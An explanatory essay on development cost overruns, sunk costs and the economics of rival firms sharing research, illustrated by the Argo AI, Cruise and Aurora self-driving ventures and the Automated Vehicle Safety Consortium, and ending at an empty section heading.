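# Cost overruns, joint ventures and shared safety work among rival developers

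## How development costs, consolidation and safety norms are connected

Developing a new technology often costs more than its backers expected, and rivals sometimes respond by sharing the expense. Car makers have jointly funded self-driving systems, drug companies pool some laboratory results, and chip makers split the cost of research and machinery. Rivals may share a single research programme or go as far as merging. Some firms run out of money and leave the market. Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent developers, whether through merger, acquisition or exit.

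Development costs and consolidation can change how carefully developers test a technology before they sell it. Two companies that merge may combine their test data and stop rushing to beat each other to market, but they may also close one of their two safety teams to save money. The same issue now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where the leading developers were planning a common standards body by late 2026.

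### Overruns and escalation

A cost overrun is spending on a project beyond its budget at the time of approval. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) compares actual with estimated cost in constant prices, to exclude inflation. A project approved at $1 billion that costs $1.5 billion has an overrun of 50%.

The size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Estimates tend to rise as a project nears construction, so the same project can show a large overrun against its first business case and a small one against the final contract. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had good information. Two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer the budget at contracting, which gives smaller overruns. The later budget is fine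 for judging a contractor, but the earlier one is better for judging whether a developer faces a bill it did not foresee.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford, has spent decades building a database of such projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types, of which 5,596 (51%) went over budget. The average overrun varies widely by type, as this selection shows.

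| Project type | Number of projects | Mean overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

The 51% is far below the figure people usually quote, which is that nine out of ten megaprojects (ventures of roughly a billion dollars or more) go over budget (Flyvbjerg, 2014, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*). Part of the gap probably comes from the mix of projects. Nearly half of the 2026 sample is IT, and 59% of IT projects in a 2023 edition of the database finished on or under budget (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024, *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*). But the mix can't explain the whole gap, since 42% of roads in that edition also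 met their budgets. Nine in ten now looks too high as a general rule, though it still fits nuclear power, where only 3% of plants met their budgets.

IT stands out in the table because most projects meet their budgets, yet the average overrun is 73%. A minority of very large overruns pulls the average up. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) fitted a Pareto distribution to the overruns, in which the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. The smaller α is, the more common extreme overruns are. At α = 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average does not settle on a fixed value as more projects are added. IT was the only one of the 23 project types in that range. A manager who sets a reserve from the average of past IT projects therefore has very little protection.

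Projects that repeat a standard unit, such as a solar cell, are at the other end of the table. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute their low overruns to this repetition and the high overruns to one-off design. A new technology is usually closer to the one-off end, at least at first. The figures are only a rough guide to research and development, because they cover projects with a formal approval and a definite finish, and an attempt to invent something may have neither. They may also understate the average overrun, because organisations that keep and share good records tend to be better managed.

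An overrun can ruin a private company. Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel tunnel, told its first investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Flyvbjerg reports that construction costs went 80% over budget and financing costs 140%, revenues were half the forecast, and the company became insolvent.

Cost escalation is different from a cost overrun. RAND Europe's *Response strategies to cost escalation of defence equipment* (2017) uses "cost escalation" for the tendency of costs to rise over successive generations of equipment. A programme can therefore meet its budget and still cost several times as much as its predecessor. Hove and Lillekvelland (2015), in *Defence investment cost escalation*, give the example of American fighter aircraft, from the F-16A/B to the F-22A, and count only increases beyond inflation.

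Military equipment gets more expensive partly because it is what the European Defence Agency's *Defence equipment cost inflation in Europe* calls a "tournament" good. A fighter is worth having if it beats the other side's fighter, so each side keeps paying for more performance. The American Norman Augustine extrapolated the rise in costs and suggested that by 2054 the US military could afford only one aircraft.

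For potential partners, cost overruns and cost escalation differ mostly in timing. An overrun happens mid-project, when a firm may need cash quickly and has little bargaining power, whereas firms can see escalation coming years ahead. One would expect overruns to lead to rescues and escalation to lead to planned cost sharing, though many real cases involve both.

### Money already spent

Suppose a company has spent $1.2 billion on a system that its board approved at $1 billion. Finishing it will cost another $600 million, and the finished product will be worth $900 million. The project as a whole loses money, because it costs $1.8 billion and produces something worth half that. The company should still finish it, because spending another $600 million now brings in $900 million. The $1.2 billion is a sunk cost, which the company can't recover whether it finishes or stops.

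Now suppose another firm offers $400 million for the half-built system. Finishing then costs $600 million plus the $400 million forgone, and the company should sell. In general, it should continue only if

*V* > *R* + *S*,

where *V* is the value of the finished project, *R* the remaining cost and *S* what the existing assets would bring in their best other use. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, has the same rule. Officials must leave sunk costs out, but they should count the alternative uses of resources already paid for.

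People find it hard to ignore money they have already spent. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company with a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a competitor starts selling a plane that does the same job, flies faster and costs less to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Arkes and Blumer then asked another group whether to spend the company's last $1 million of research funds on starting such a project, given the same competitor, and only 10 of 60 said yes. When they raised the sum in that version to $10 million, the result was the same.

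In a follow-up, students who had already "invested" also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41% against 34%. These were hypothetical questions, and Arkes and Blumer concede that the results from their more elaborate stories could have other explanations. The follow-up still matters most for safety, because it suggests that past spending can bias how a person interprets the facts. A late test result showing a dangerous fault should raise *R* (the repair) or lower *V*, but people who have already spent billions may be tempted to explain it away. The American space industry calls the rush to launch despite warning signs "go fever", a term that dates from the aftermath of the Apollo 1 fire in 1967.

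Some people exploit the sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licence, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010), however, argues that reacting to past spending is often rational because of the information it reveals, concern for reputation, or limits on money and time. A developer that abandons projects at the first setback may struggle to find partners for the next one. Money already spent also limits how much a firm can still borrow. These are good reasons to consider past spending, but each matters because of its effect on the future, so the inequality still holds if *V* and *R* include those effects.

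### Five ways for rivals to combine

A firm that wants to continue but cannot comfortably pay *R* alone can bring in a competitor in several ways. The table lists these from shallowest to deepest and gives the usual arrangement for each, though contracts vary a good deal.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who makes the safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Each firm, for its own work | Each firm keeps its own and lets the others use it on agreed terms | Each firm, for its own products |
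| Standards body | Members, through fees and staff time | The body owns the standard; firms keep their technology | Members agree the standard; each firm decides whether to release, unless a law or contract makes the standard binding |
| Research consortium | Members, sometimes with public money | Members share rights to the joint results | The consortium, for its own experiments; each firm, for its own products |
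| Jointly owned company (joint venture) | The parent firms, in agreed shares | The venture, often with licences to the parents | The venture's managers and board; a parent may decide again before selling a product under its own name |
| Merger | The merged firm | The merged firm | One management |

The table lists drug companies that pool toxicology data near the top, with the planned AI standards body one row below. Consortia usually limit themselves to pre-competitive work, which is research whose results rivals will share because none expects to win customers with it alone. Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen funded, was a joint venture.

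Firms can share development costs well before they share decisions about safety. Members of a consortium may spend heavily together for years while each still decides alone when its own product is ready, so one member's bad judgment does not make the others' products worse. A joint venture puts one board in charge of a system that two companies would otherwise have built separately, and a merger puts one management in charge of everything. This helps if the management is careful, but a careless management's mistakes affect more products, and there is one fewer independent competitor whose better record might expose them.

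Of the five forms, only a merger always reduces the number of independent developers. A joint venture reduces it if the parents shut down their own programmes, and the other three leave it unchanged. The number can also fall when a firm stops development without combining with another.

Competition authorities watch all five, since rivals who meet to discuss testing could also discuss prices. American firms have had less guidance than usual on which collaborations are legal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice issued guidelines on joint ventures, research agreements and information exchanges in 2000, as Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* describes, and withdrew them in 2024. In 2026 they asked the public what a replacement should cover.

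### What counts as a safety norm

A safety norm is a practice for testing, disclosing or limiting risk that developers expect of one another. One car maker's policy of publishing its crash data becomes an industry norm when its competitors publish theirs too and any company that stopped would have to explain why. If that expectation fades, each firm has a reason to cut its effort before the others do, which is how a race to the bottom starts.

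Nobody can observe an expectation directly, and public promises take little effort to make. Conduct is easier to check, beginning with money and staff. The useful measure is safety spending as a share of development spending, because a company that triples its engineering budget but keeps the same ten safety specialists has reduced its relative safety effort without cutting any jobs. For tests before release, it matters whether the firm set the pass mark before it saw the results.

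Incident disclosures are harder to interpret because a rising count can mean more accidents or more candid reporting. Telling these apart requires a stable reporting rule and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or patients treated. Outside review is a much stronger check when reviewers choose what to examine and can publish without permission than when they see a prepared selection under a confidentiality agreement.

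A developer's willingness to delay is probably the most telling sign of its commitment to safety, because delay is expensive. Flyvbjerg reports that each extra year on a major construction project is associated with an average increase in cost overrun of 4.64 percentage points. For a project the size of London's Crossrail railway, which he put at $26 billion, that comes to $1.2 billion a year, or $3.3 million a day. Accepting such a cost because of a test result is stronger evidence of commitment than publishing a policy. However, a firm can present an ordinary engineering delay as caution, so a delay is good evidence only if the safety finding came first and someone outside the firm can confirm that it did.

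### Three questions to keep apart

High costs can make a technology safer by bringing rivals together only if cost pressure causes the cooperation, the cooperation covers safety, and safety then improves. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the previous steps hold, should give all three together a chance of about 34%.

It is not obvious that cost pressure causes cooperation, because firms also combine to enter a market, hire a team of engineers or get rid of a competitor. Their own explanations are weak evidence, since a company that wants to remove a rival has good reason to tell the authorities that it is sharing costs. The timing of a deal and the firm's finances are more informative. A deal that closely follows a large overrun is stronger evidence of cost pressure if the firm is short of cash than if it is rich.

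Whether cooperation covers safety depends on what the partners agreed to do. Some manufacturers may share only failure reports, while others can share a factory for a decade without exchanging any. The size of a deal doesn't indicate how much it will improve safety, and a cheap exchange of test data may do more than a merger worth billions.

An improvement in safety means better outcomes, such as fewer crashes per mile, injuries per patient or failures in use. Higher safety spending doesn't prove that safety has improved, because a firm can spend heavily on the wrong tests. Simply comparing the years before and after a merger doesn't prove it either. Most technologies become safer with experience whoever owns them, so the comparison makes any merger look better for safety than it was. Firms that combine under cost pressure are also often in trouble already, and a shortage of money may have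 damaged safety before the deal. A fair test needs similar firms that faced the same pressure over the same period and stayed independent, but an industry with only a handful of developers may not have any.

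## Why rising costs lead rivals to share development

Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of machine. If only one finishes, it will earn $10 billion. If both finish, each will earn $6 billion. Competition lowers prices, but two designs attract some customers whom one would miss. The companies could instead fund a single development effort and each sell its own version of the result. Coordinating would cost each company $1 billion, through such things as legal work and slower decisions.

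Half-finished work has no resale value here, so each company only has to compare future earnings with the remaining cost, *R*. In billions of dollars, each company makes 6 − *R* if both develop separately, and 6 − *R*/2 − 1, or 5 − *R*/2, if they form a joint venture. If only one company remains, it makes 10 − *R*.

| Remaining cost *R* | Each of two separate developers | Each joint-venture partner | Sole survivor |
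|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | −5 | −0.5 | −1 |

When *R* is below 6, both companies can run separate programmes, although sharing is more profitable once *R* passes 2. Between 6 and 10, the market can't support two separate programmes, but it can support either a joint venture or one company if the other drops out. Above 10, both companies should stop.

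Rising costs can lead rivals to form a joint venture and later abandon it. The companies might start separately, each expecting to spend 1.5, and form a venture when the estimate jumps to 8. They spend 3 together and expect to spend another 5, but their engineers then raise the estimate of the remaining cost to 11. Each partner would lose 0.5 by finishing, so they stop and cannot recover the 3 they spent.

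Even a viable joint venture is far from certain to form. At *R* = 8, a sole survivor makes 2 and a partner makes only 1, so each company would rather the other quit than share development with it. A rich company may keep spending in the hope that its rival runs out of money first, but if neither quits, both lose 2.

Close competitors have even less reason to share. If two sellers would earn 4 each instead of 6, a partner makes 3 − *R*/2, so the venture stops being worthwhile when *R* reaches 6. A sole developer can continue until *R* reaches 10. Between those values, cost pressure leads to exit or merger, leaving customers with one seller.

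### Paying once for each dead end

Developers also have reason to pool their research because they often don't know which technical approach will work. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022), in *Research Joint Ventures*, model two firms choosing among many research projects, only one of which will succeed. Each firm has a limited budget and must pay interest to borrow more. When the firms work separately, both fund the cheapest projects, so they both pay for the same failures.

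In a simplified version, two firms are looking for the one battery design that works among four equally likely candidates, which cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 to test. Each firm has 3 to spend and cannot borrow. Working separately, each firm tests the two cheapest designs, so they spend 6 in total for a 50% chance of success. If they pool the same 6, they can test the three cheapest designs and have a 75% chance.

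However, the partners may prefer to keep the savings. A firm that innovates alone gets ahead of its rival, but in a joint venture neither partner gets ahead because both receive the result. Brunner and colleagues call competition "soft" when keeping the rival behind is worth less to a firm than advancing together. Competition between the machine makers above is soft, since keeping the rival behind is worth 4 (10 − 6) and advancing together is worth 6.

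In the model, a joint venture always raises the chance of success when competition is soft. When competition is stronger, it does so only if borrowing is expensive enough and the firms' own budgets are large enough to pay for a wider search. Total research spending then stays the same or falls even though success becomes more likely, so a drop in spending after a deal is not enough to show that innovation has suffered.

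Some ventures in the model are profitable even though they make innovation less likely, because the partners save so much on research. Over a wide range of conditions, a merged firm would fund the same projects as a venture, so a merger would remove a competitor without any gain in research. These results leave out the cost of setting up and governing a venture, and they assume that the partners don't use the venture to fix prices.

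Brunner and colleagues point to car makers, which face high costs and uncertainty about which battery technology will succeed. Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi agreed to invest $26 billion in common platforms for electric vehicles, and Ford and BMW both invested in a start-up developing solid-state batteries. The deals fit the model but don't test it, since nobody can observe what the same firms would have done separately.

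### Spillovers and the research budget

Most economic theory on joint research starts from spillovers rather than shortages of cash. A spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) examines when two competitors would do more research by setting their budgets together.

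Their firms sell the same product at the price

*P* = *a* − *bQ*,

where *Q* is the total quantity sold, *a* is the price at which nobody buys and *b* is how fast the price falls as sales grow. Research lowers production costs. If firm 1 does an amount *x*₁ and firm 2 does *x*₂, firm 1's cost per unit is

*A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂.

Here *A* is the cost without any research and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. An amount of research *x* costs γ*x*²/2, so doubling the research quadruples its cost.

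The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. Working backwards, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin find that firm 1 will produce

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*.

The effect of cooperation depends on the last term, 2β − 1, which measures how firm 2's research affects firm 1. Each unit of that research lowers firm 1's costs by β, but it also lowers firm 2's costs by 1, making firm 2 a tougher competitor. A firm's own costs affect its output twice as much as its rival's costs do, so the net effect is 2β − 1. Each firm's research therefore hurts the other when β is below 0.5 and helps it when β is above 0.5.

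Firms that set their budgets separately ignore this effect, and each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they set their budgets together to maximise joint profit, but still compete for customers, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

The table gives results for *a* = 30, *A* = 20, *b* = 1 and γ = 2. It also includes a merger, in which the firms jointly choose both research and output.

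| Spillover | Arrangement | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | Separate | 2.63 | 21.23 | 12.3 |
| β = 0.2 | Joint research only | 1.59 | 22.06 | 13.2 |
| β = 0.2 | Merger | 1.83 | 23.90 | 15.2 |
| β = 0.8 | Separate | 1.75 | 21.23 | 16.2 |
| β = 0.8 | Joint research only | 3.13 | 19.58 | 17.4 |
| β = 0.8 | Merger | 3.78 | 21.60 | 21.0 |

With the small spillover, cooperation cuts research from 2.63 to 1.59, because the partners stop spending money to take sales from each other. With the large spillover, cooperation raises research from 1.75 to 3.13, because each partner now considers how its research benefits the other. At β = 0.5, research is 2.22 with or without cooperation.

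Cooperation raises profits in both cases, so the fact that firms want a deal doesn't show that it will increase research. A merger with the large spillover produces the most research, but customers pay slightly more than if the firms had stayed separate. The original article ranked a merger above separate firms for research when spillovers are small. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reversed that ranking in an erratum under the same title. The correction agrees with the table's figures of 2.63 for separate firms and 1.83 for a merger.

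The erratum also discusses what determines β. Knowledge from early, generic research tends to leak more than knowledge from work on a specific product, which helps explain why rivals often limit cooperation to pre-competitive work. Knowledge of a hazard common to every firm's product might also leak easily, although spending on safety needs a separate model. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial", and it assumes only two identical firms and no uncertainty about whether research will succeed. Later work extended the results to a wide class of markets with few sellers, so the role of spillovers probably doesn't depend on these particular formulas.

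### Sharing the results as well

The partners in this model set their budgets together, but no more knowledge passes between them than before. A venture can also pool everything it learns, which raises β to 1 among its members. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang analysed such ventures in 1992. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (1993), Kamien and Zang summarise the earlier finding that full sharing combined with joint budgets gives lower prices and higher profits than either measure alone or no cooperation.

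The formulas above give the same ranking. Take two firms with a natural spillover of 0.2 and the same values as before.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2.63 | 21.23 | 12.3 |
| Joint budgets only | 1.59 | 22.06 | 13.2 |
| Shared results only | 1.43 | 21.43 | 16.3 |
| Shared results and joint budgets | 4.00 | 18.00 | 20.0 |

Customers gain only when rival firms both share research results and have joint research budgets. Sharing results alone discourages research, because each firm hands its rival the full benefit of anything it discovers, while joint budgets alone lead the firms to compete less hard. An agreement to exchange findings could therefore reduce research unless it also commits the members to fund some.

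Even then, an industry-wide venture isn't always best. Kamien and Zang show that splitting it into competing ventures can lower prices further, and that when it does, two ventures are best. Members may also want to keep rivals out. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) presents a model in which larger ventures have lower costs and one that includes every firm would be best for society. That venture typically forms only if any firm may join. When members control admission, they prefer to leave some rivals outside with higher costs.

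### When firms choose how much to spend

The firms discussed so far needed partners because of costs they did not choose. The economist John Sutton studied markets in which firms drive up costs themselves. *Technological concentrations* (Times Higher Education, 2000) explains that Sutton divides sunk costs into exogenous and endogenous ones. Technology fixes exogenous costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose to take on endogenous costs, such as research or advertising, to win customers.

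The number of firms a growing market can support depends on whether their sunk costs grow with it. In a standard model of competition, each of *N* equal firms in a market of size *M* earns *M*/*N*² before paying its sunk cost. If that cost is fixed at 1, a market of 100 can support 10 firms and a market of 400 can support 20. But if firms compete through research, and the amount each must spend to keep up grows with the market, to *M*/16, then only four firms can survive at either size, and the extra revenue in the larger market goes into better products.

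Sutton's theory sets a lower bound on concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate a market. Below that level, the market would have too many firms for all of them to cover their costs. The bound depends on a quantity Sutton calls alpha. Vahaly, in a review of Sutton's 1998 book, describes alpha as comparing a newcomer's profitability with existing firms' research spending. If one firm can take a large share of the market by heavily outspending many small ones, the small firms can't survive.

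The evidence for the theory is fairly good. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries, with advertising as the main endogenous cost. Robinson and Chiang's *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996) confirmed most of the predictions with other data. Minimum concentration was higher where sunk costs were endogenous, and it fell more slowly as the market grew. Marín and Siotis's *Innovation and Market Structure* found strong support in the chemical industry, where the escalating cost is research.

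Film is an early example of escalating costs. In *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, Bakker links the dominance of eight surviving companies to sunk costs that rose while the American market was growing quickly. European producers at times supplied half the US market in the 1900s but had almost disappeared from it by 1920.

A lower bound on market concentration doesn't justify every merger. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that the bound could be quite low and that actual markets may be more concentrated than they need to be. Two firms that say rising costs force them to combine may be in a market that could support both.

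Endogenous costs also make cost sharing a less reliable remedy. Partners who halve their bill may spend the savings on a better product, which forces competitors outside the venture to spend more. The partners could end up paying as much as before and still need to share costs.

### Where pooling breaks down

Partners may free ride when their contributions are hard to measure. Suppose $1 million of extra engineering effort raises a venture's value by $1.5 million, which two partners split equally. The effort is worthwhile for the pair, but a partner that funds it alone receives only $750,000 in return, so it would rather hold back. A contract can require cash payments, which are easy to check, but it can hardly force a company to send its best engineers.

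Companies usually continue private research alongside a joint programme, so they have other work for their engineers. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* (Atallah, 2004) models two competitors that do both. In the model, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of their total research, and it grows with spillovers.

Partners also worry that a rival will learn more than they meant to share. Majewski, in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, studied the contracts of 142 American research ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which reduces members' potential antitrust damages. Of 128 ventures in one analysis, 56 paid an outside party to do most of the research, and only 19 let scientists or engineers move between members' sites. Some contracts gave every member a veto over licensing the results to outsiders.

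Direct competitors were the most likely to outsource their joint work. A rise of one standard deviation in how closely the members competed raised the estimated probability of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%. Majewski sees this as a defence against free riding and leakage, since the members can split the cost evenly without opening their laboratories to each other. That motive is inferred from the contracts, which only 15% of registered ventures had submitted. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with theories in which partners share everything they know, because it suggests that rivals can halve their costs on a project while learning very little about each other's methods or mistakes.

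Unequal partners have trouble agreeing on who pays what. If the smaller of the two machine makers would earn only 4 from the finished product while the larger still earns 6, splitting the remaining cost of 7 equally leaves the larger with a gain of 1.5 and the smaller with a loss of 0.5. The project is still worth 1 to the pair, so the larger partner could save it by paying 4.25 and leaving 2.75 to the other. But each has a reason to understate its expected sales, and every new overrun restarts the negotiation.

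A partner's right to stop paying causes the hardest problem. Few companies would join without it, because they might have to finish a project that had become worthless. Yet the right leaves the other partner exposed, as Ford's exit from Argo AI showed. Suppose two equal machine makers have 8 left to spend, and one leaves. If it gives up its claim to the product, the remaining company becomes the sole developer and can still make a profit of 2, provided it can find 8 instead of the 5 it had planned to spend. If the departing company keeps the right to sell the product, the remaining company would spend 8 to earn 6, so it should stop too.

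A company can also threaten to leave to get better terms. Its partner makes 1 if the venture continues and nothing if it collapses, so a partner that can't raise money elsewhere would pay up to 1 more to keep it going. A contract that makes a departing company forfeit its rights weakens this threat, but it also makes each company more cautious about joining.

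## Self-driving cars: Argo, Cruise and Aurora

In October 2022, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained why the company would close Argo AI, its joint venture with Volkswagen (VW). He estimated that companies had invested more than $100 billion in driverless cars, and said none had found a way to make a profit from them at scale (Ford, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022).

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver can look away some of the time. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision under set conditions, such as within one city. Robotaxis, which are taxis without drivers, need Level 4. Ford, General Motors (GM) and Uber all tried to build them, and all had stopped by the end of 2024.

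### Argo AI

Bryan Salesky, formerly of Google's self-driving project, and Peter Rander, formerly of Uber's, founded Argo in late 2016. Ford committed $1 billion over five years in February 2017. VW completed its investment in June 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit worth $1.6 billion, as Naughton and Rauwald (2020) reported in *The self-driving car race heats up*. Ford and VW then each owned 39% of Argo, which was worth $7.5 billion, according to Quartz. VW folded its own unit into Argo, which left one fewer independent developer.

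The deal was openly intended, in part, to share costs. John Lawler, who ran Ford's self-driving business, wrote that Ford would not reduce its overall spending on autonomous vehicles and would move the money it saved into services for its own customers. Sutton's work on endogenous costs would predict this.

The venture lasted a little over two years after VW's money arrived. In July 2022 Argo laid off 150 people and closed its Washington DC operation, where it had been testing grocery deliveries, as Wessling (2022) reported in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*. In September it announced a robotaxi service in Austin with the ride-hailing company Lyft. On 26 October Ford announced that Argo would close, and wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion. The write-down measures the stake's loss in value, so it doesn't show how far Argo went over budget.

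Ford had $32 billion in cash, and Lawler, by then its chief financial officer, told analysts that "we're not capital constrained". But he expected to wait more than five years for a return on full self-driving, and Farley thought the technology would need billions of dollars more. Lienert and White (2022) also pointed to the rising cost of electric vehicles, which competed for the same funds.

In the earlier inequality, *V* > *R* + *S*, Ford had lowered its estimate of *V* because profits were further away. *R* still ran to billions. *S* was high because Argo's engineers could work on driver assistance, which Ford could sell much sooner. None of this depends on the money already spent, so Ford seems to have avoided the sunk-cost trap. The chief executives who had agreed the partnership no longer ran either company, which may have helped.

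Ford's decision to leave Argo led VW to do the same, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Argo could not find new investors, and no owner was willing to fund it alone.

### Cruise

GM took control of Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, for $581 million in 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Honda joined in 2018 and promised $2.75 billion, including $2 billion over 12 years. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. When Ford abandoned Argo that autumn, GM was increasing its investment in Cruise.

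GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on personal vehicles, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise by then, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Mathews (2024) reported that the decision was a surprise because GM executives had insisted for more than a year that they were still committed to Cruise.

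GM's statement does not mention the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The crash took Cruise off the road for months and led to the departure of most of its senior managers, which made catching up with competitors slower and more expensive. The immediate reason for the closure was probably cost, which this safety failure had helped to raise.

### Uber's division and Aurora

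Uber announced in December 2020 that the start-up Aurora would take over its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG). Uber gave up the division and invested $400 million in Aurora in return for about a quarter of the enlarged company. Uber was losing money in the pandemic and had promised investors an adjusted profit by the end of 2021. Financial pressure on the seller is easier to see in this deal than in the other two.

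Around the same time, according to Quartz, Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary, Cruise bought the start-up Voyage, and the delivery robot company Nuro bought Ike, a self-driving truck company. Most of these deals moved a whole team to a new owner, with no cost sharing afterwards.

### BMW, Daimler and Waymo

Working together can also cost rivals more than it saves, as in the machine makers' example. BMW and Daimler agreed in 2019 to develop automated driving together but suspended the work in June 2020. After talks with each other and with suppliers, they had concluded that a shared technology platform would cost too much in the business conditions of the time. Both companies already had their own systems, so part of the cost of cooperating was replacing work they had done.

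Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, never merged with a rival or formed a joint venture to develop its system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has funded Waymo and still controls it, but Waymo has also sold shares to outside investors since 2020, including in a $16 billion round in February 2026. Raising money from investors who don't make cars let Waymo share the expense without sharing its technology with a competitor. Only a company that investors expect to succeed can raise money this way, and Argo had looked for such investors and found none.

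Aurora concentrated on trucks and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck manufacturer Paccar, though Aurora maintained that its system did not need one. Paccar influenced this safety decision through a supply contract, without owning any part of Aurora's programme. VW turned to the supplier Mobileye for self-driving technology and in 2025 announced a plan with Uber to offer rides in Los Angeles from 2026.

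The companies behind Argo, Honda's investment in Cruise, and the BMW and Daimler alliance all named sharing costs as a purpose, but none of those arrangements lasted. The developers that kept going either had one controlling owner or raised money from the stock market.

### Safety standards that members support

Car makers did most of their joint work on safety outside these deals. In April 2019, Ford, GM, Toyota and the engineering standards organisation SAE International set up the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). According to AVSC's chronology, Uber ATG, Daimler, Lyft, Honda and VW joined by the end of that year. Cruise was a member by September 2019. Waymo joined only in January 2023, and Zoox and Torc Robotics followed that November.

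The consortium publishes what it calls best practices, along with some less formal guidance. These are the main ones whose release it dates.

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Choosing, training and overseeing the human drivers who supervise test cars |
| April 2020 | Describing the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself |
| July 2020 | Letting passengers stop the car or call for help in an emergency |
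| November 2021 | Judging whether a car can handle the driving situations it will meet |
| April 2023 | Managing the risks of changes to a vehicle's design |
| July 2023 | Monitoring and improving cars after deployment |
| November 2023 | Helping cars remotely |
| May 2024 | Explaining a company's approach to safety to the public |

AVSC's *Who We Are* says members "support" these documents, but mentions no inspections and no penalty for ignoring them. The documents also leave the largest decisions to each company. Members agreed on how to train safety drivers, for example, but each company chose when to remove them from its cars. The consortium places its work in the development stage, before a company decides to deploy.

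AVSC's *Stepping Forward for Safer Automated Vehicle Deployments* cites more than 25,000 document downloads from 30 countries as evidence of the group's influence. Car makers and technology companies account for 15% of the organisations in its breakdown, and suppliers for 22%. The downloads show interest in the documents, but not whether anyone tested cars differently afterwards.

Argo offers better evidence of a change in conduct, because it let outsiders compare its procedures with the consortium's. In December 2021 TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, reported that Argo's selection, training and oversight of test drivers met the AVSC best practice and an SAE standard for road testing, and exceeded them in places. Argo's test drivers took a four-week course. The audit is good evidence that Argo took the best practice seriously, but it covered the people supervising the cars and did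 not assess how safely the cars drove by themselves.

Eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, VW, Intel and the Chinese technology company Baidu, published "Safety First for Automated Driving" in 2019. The 146-page paper sets out 12 principles for designing and testing automated vehicles, such as recording data and behaving predictably in traffic. VentureBeat noted that Waymo, Cruise, Aurora, Tesla, Zoox, Nvidia, Pony.ai and Yandex did not contribute. Waymo had some of the most relevant experience, with more than 1,000 riders already using its commercial service. A spokesperson for the group said that anyone who asked could have taken part.

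Companies may have been reluctant to commit partly because nobody could yet measure how safe their cars were. VentureBeat cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would need to travel 11 billion miles to produce reliable statistics on their safety. Test cars in California had covered about 2 million miles in the previous year. At that rate, collecting the data would take 5,500 years. Until fleets grew much larger, developers had to use their designs and procedures to argue that their cars were safe, which is the purpose of a safety case.

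### What Aurora kept and Argo dispersed

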